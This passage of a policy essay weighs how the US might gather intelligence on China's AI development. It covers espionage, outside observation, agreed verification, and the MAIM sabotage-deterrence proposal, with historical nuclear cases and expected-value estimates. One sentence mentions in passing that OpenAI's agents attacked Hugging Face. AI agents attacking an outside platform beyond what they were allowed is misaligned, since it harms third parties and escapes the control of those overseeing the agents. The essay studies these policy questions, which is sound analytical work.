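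An American agency could make the same error about AI. If the official asks only for signs that China is racing, she will receive reports of new data centres, chip purchases and newly hired researchers, which a careful country would have too. She should also ask for signs of care, such as a delayed release or a tester with the power to block a release, and tell her officers to report when they have looked for such signs and found none.

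### What American agencies say they are looking at

The Annual Threat Assessment, which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March, is the best public guide to current American priorities. It calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says China aims to replace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. It lists China's strengths as talent, data, government money and partnerships abroad, and describes how armies have used AI to choose targets in recent wars.

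They also write, about AI in general, that humans must keep control of the machines and that developers need to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before deploying it widely. Neither the section on AI nor the overview of China assesses how Chinese developers test, limit or secure their systems. The 2025 edition seems to have had a similar emphasis. The passages from it in Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* concern China's strategy for overtaking the United States and the Chinese military's likely use of language models for fake news and cyberattacks.

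This is only slight evidence about what the agencies know. They offer policymakers more in classified briefings, and they finished the assessment on March 14, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the public emphasis fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that intelligence organisations concentrate on an adversary's capabilities. An official who wants reports on Chinese testing probably can't assume someone is already writing them.

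In the assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community also judges that adversaries probably keep offensive chemical and biological programmes partly because they think the United States and its allies have them. If that is right, they are repeating the old Soviet error about American germ weapons, and a mistaken belief about a rival is still helping to sustain dangerous work.

China may see American AI projects more clearly than the United States sees Chinese ones. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, predicts that China will watch American AI development closely and that American security probably won't be good enough to stop it from following technical progress inside the projects. Anthropic's isolated clusters are an attempt to prevent this.

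### The case for spying

Espionage can correct a false alarm when public information would not. Satellite images showed that the Soviet Union did not have the lead in missiles that Americans had feared in the "missile gap". The Alsos mission found that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb, but too late to affect the decision to build an American one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the German threat seriously, said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

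Gordievsky is an even better example, because he could report what Soviet leaders feared. Many Western officials had dismissed Soviet talk of an American attack as propaganda. He told the British that the fear was real, and they passed this on to Washington. Ronald Reagan later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were truly afraid of the United States. Other evidence also influenced Reagan, so nobody can say how much of his softer tone from 1984 was due to Gordievsky. A public Soviet statement could hardly have been as convincing, since a government that wanted sympathy would have claimed to be afraid even if it wasn't.

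A more ambitious argument makes intelligence about rivals' AI projects the basis of deterrence. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened state would sabotage the project first, by cyberattack or, if necessary, with missiles. If each side knows this, they argued, neither will try for sole control. They called this condition *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM.

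For such a threat to work, an attack has to depend on what the rival does. A state has a reason to stay below the forbidden level of AI development only if:

(chance of attack if it crosses − chance of attack if it doesn't) × harm from an attack > gain from crossing

Suppose a state would gain 1 by crossing the line and lose 3 if attacked. If good intelligence leads to an attack on 90% of states that cross and 5% of those that don't, crossing adds 2.55 to the state's expected loss. That is more than it gains, so the threat works. If poor intelligence makes the two chances 50% and 30%, crossing adds only 0.6, and the threat fails because stopping would not make the state much safer.

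False alarms are a problem even with good intelligence. If a rival has a 2% chance of crossing the line in a given year, and the agency's warning system has the 90% and 5% rates above, about 73% of its alarms will be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had not crossed the line.

Critics have focused on this weakness. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that observing a rival's project is harder than the proposal assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that the forbidden level is unclear and that sabotage might not stop progress, which would make the threat hard to believe.

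In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. If they are right that nations would make these threats anyway, better intelligence is valuable because it would prevent some mistaken attacks. But if governments would not otherwise have threatened sabotage, preparing for it creates a new danger.

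The proposal also does little to reward safety conduct. If the forbidden level is defined by capability, a careful project that reaches it is as much a target as a reckless one. Its developers would have a reason to hide their progress and might have to hide their safety tests too, since the tests would reveal what the system could do.

### The case against spying

The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project to argue that AI espionage would probably make a catastrophe more likely. Fewer than 0.1% of the project's employees were spies, but they passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow. The most important were Klaus Fuchs, a German communist, and Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist who did not want the United States to be the only country with the bomb.

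The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of an American design. The historian David Holloway estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952. Another historian, Michael Gordin, thinks the stolen data reduced uncertainty but may have saved no time, because checking it took so much effort. The timing may have mattered, since Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans.

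The essay uses this history and Armstrong and colleagues' model to identify two dangers of espionage. Stolen techniques shrink the leader's advantage, leaving the leader less time to spend on safety. Espionage also increases enmity. The discovery in 1946 that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for Moscow may have reduced the chance of international control over nuclear weapons. In the table above, doubling enmity raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67% when µ is 1 and both capabilities are known.

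The essay also describes a case in which espionage could make the race safer. In a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a state far behind a hated rival may take extreme risks because it has no other way to win. Espionage that narrows the gap could then reduce those risks. According to the essay, the increase in enmity from espionage would probably outweigh this benefit.

A reader's comment below the essay makes the good objection that, without spying, the leader might not know it had a lead it could use to work on safety. A cautious government might assume that its rival was level, and so cut corners. The objection is weaker if a country's progress is visible and only its methods are secret, as with companies that publish benchmark scores but not training data. It is stronger for models that companies keep in-house.

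The argument about shrinking leads applies mainly to Chinese spying on the United States, since the leader has few techniques to steal from a follower. The argument about enmity applies to spying by either country. The official may want her agents to read only safety reports, but agents who can read those can often read model designs too, and a Chinese investigator who caught one would assume the agent was after the designs.

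Access to a rival's computers is even more ambiguous, because it could also be used for sabotage. The American agencies describe Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure as serving both espionage and advantage in a future conflict. Beijing would probably see American intrusions the same way, especially if it had read the proposal for deterrence by sabotage. The agencies also write that Beijing has long believed Washington wants to contain China and undermine Communist Party rule, so Beijing would take a discovered operation as confirmation.

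### Inspection and observation from outside

A state has three ways to learn more about its rival. It can spy, it can observe from outside with satellites, trade records and tests of published models, or it can agree with the rival that each may check the other's conduct.

| Method | What it can show about safety conduct | What it may miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation from outside | Weak safeguards on public models, delayed releases, new data centres | Internal tests and unreleased models | Little, though the evidence is weak |
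| Espionage | Internal test results and decisions to ignore them | Failures the developer hasn't noticed | Enmity if discovered, and planted evidence |
| Agreed verification | Whether named tests took place, and what they found | Projects the other side hasn't declared | Exposed secrets, and years of negotiation |

A less accurate source can be better than a more accurate one if it carries no risk of giving offense. If the estimated chance of Chinese restraint is 40%, outside evidence that is right 65% of the time would be worth about 0.09. The spy who was right 80% of the time was worth 0.22, but a 30% chance of capture, followed by the reaction described earlier, would reduce that to about 0.03.

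Outside observation worked well for missiles because a launch site is large and has one purpose. A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model, testing one or serving customers. Similarly, the U.S. Intelligence Community says that technologies with both civilian and military uses make weapons of mass destruction programmes harder to detect.

Spies can see more, but a government often can't use their findings publicly. American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall from secret Soviet messages. Fuchs confessed when questioned, but Hall didn't, and the American government didn't prosecute him because it was unwilling to reveal that it could read the messages. Similarly, if the official learned from an agent that a Chinese company had ignored a failed test, she might be unable to raise it with Beijing without endangering the agent, whereas she could cite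 an inspector's report without that risk.

The two superpowers eventually combined outside observation with agreement. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of checking compliance, and not to hide the relevant weapons from them. In the 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, they also accepted inspectors on their soil. No comparable agreement exists for AI. In May, according to The Cipher Brief, Bessent announced plans for a protocol on best practices, but it was meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups.

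Another advantage of agreed verification over secret knowledge is that it can change what the rival chooses. Suppose China must choose first and knows that the United States will see its choice and match it. China then expects a payoff of −1.8 from racing and 0 from holding back. A Chinese government that sees enough danger to be in a Stag Hunt would therefore hold back, and neither side would need to trust the other. If American spies could see the choice equally well but Beijing didn't know it, China would choose as it would have without verification.

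Even partial verification could be very valuable. If it raised the true chance of Chinese restraint from 40% to 60%, the official's best expected result would improve from −1.48 to −1.04. That gain of 0.44 is slightly more than the official would get from knowing China's choice with certainty when the chance of restraint is 40%. But verification that only speeds up the detection of a pause can backfire, as in Fudenberg and Koh's race.

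The official therefore has a reason to let Beijing see some American safety work, as long as the work is good. She would have to choose what to show, because test results can reveal how capable a system is, and in a close and decisive race that knowledge might lead both sides to skimp on safety. Evidence that a company had tested a system and delayed it would be safer to share than its test scores.

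Beijing may trust American documents its spies steal more than those Washington hands over, since the stolen ones don't appear to have been written for a Chinese reader. But its analysts also have to consider that Washington may have planted them, as it did with the false reports about germ weapons.
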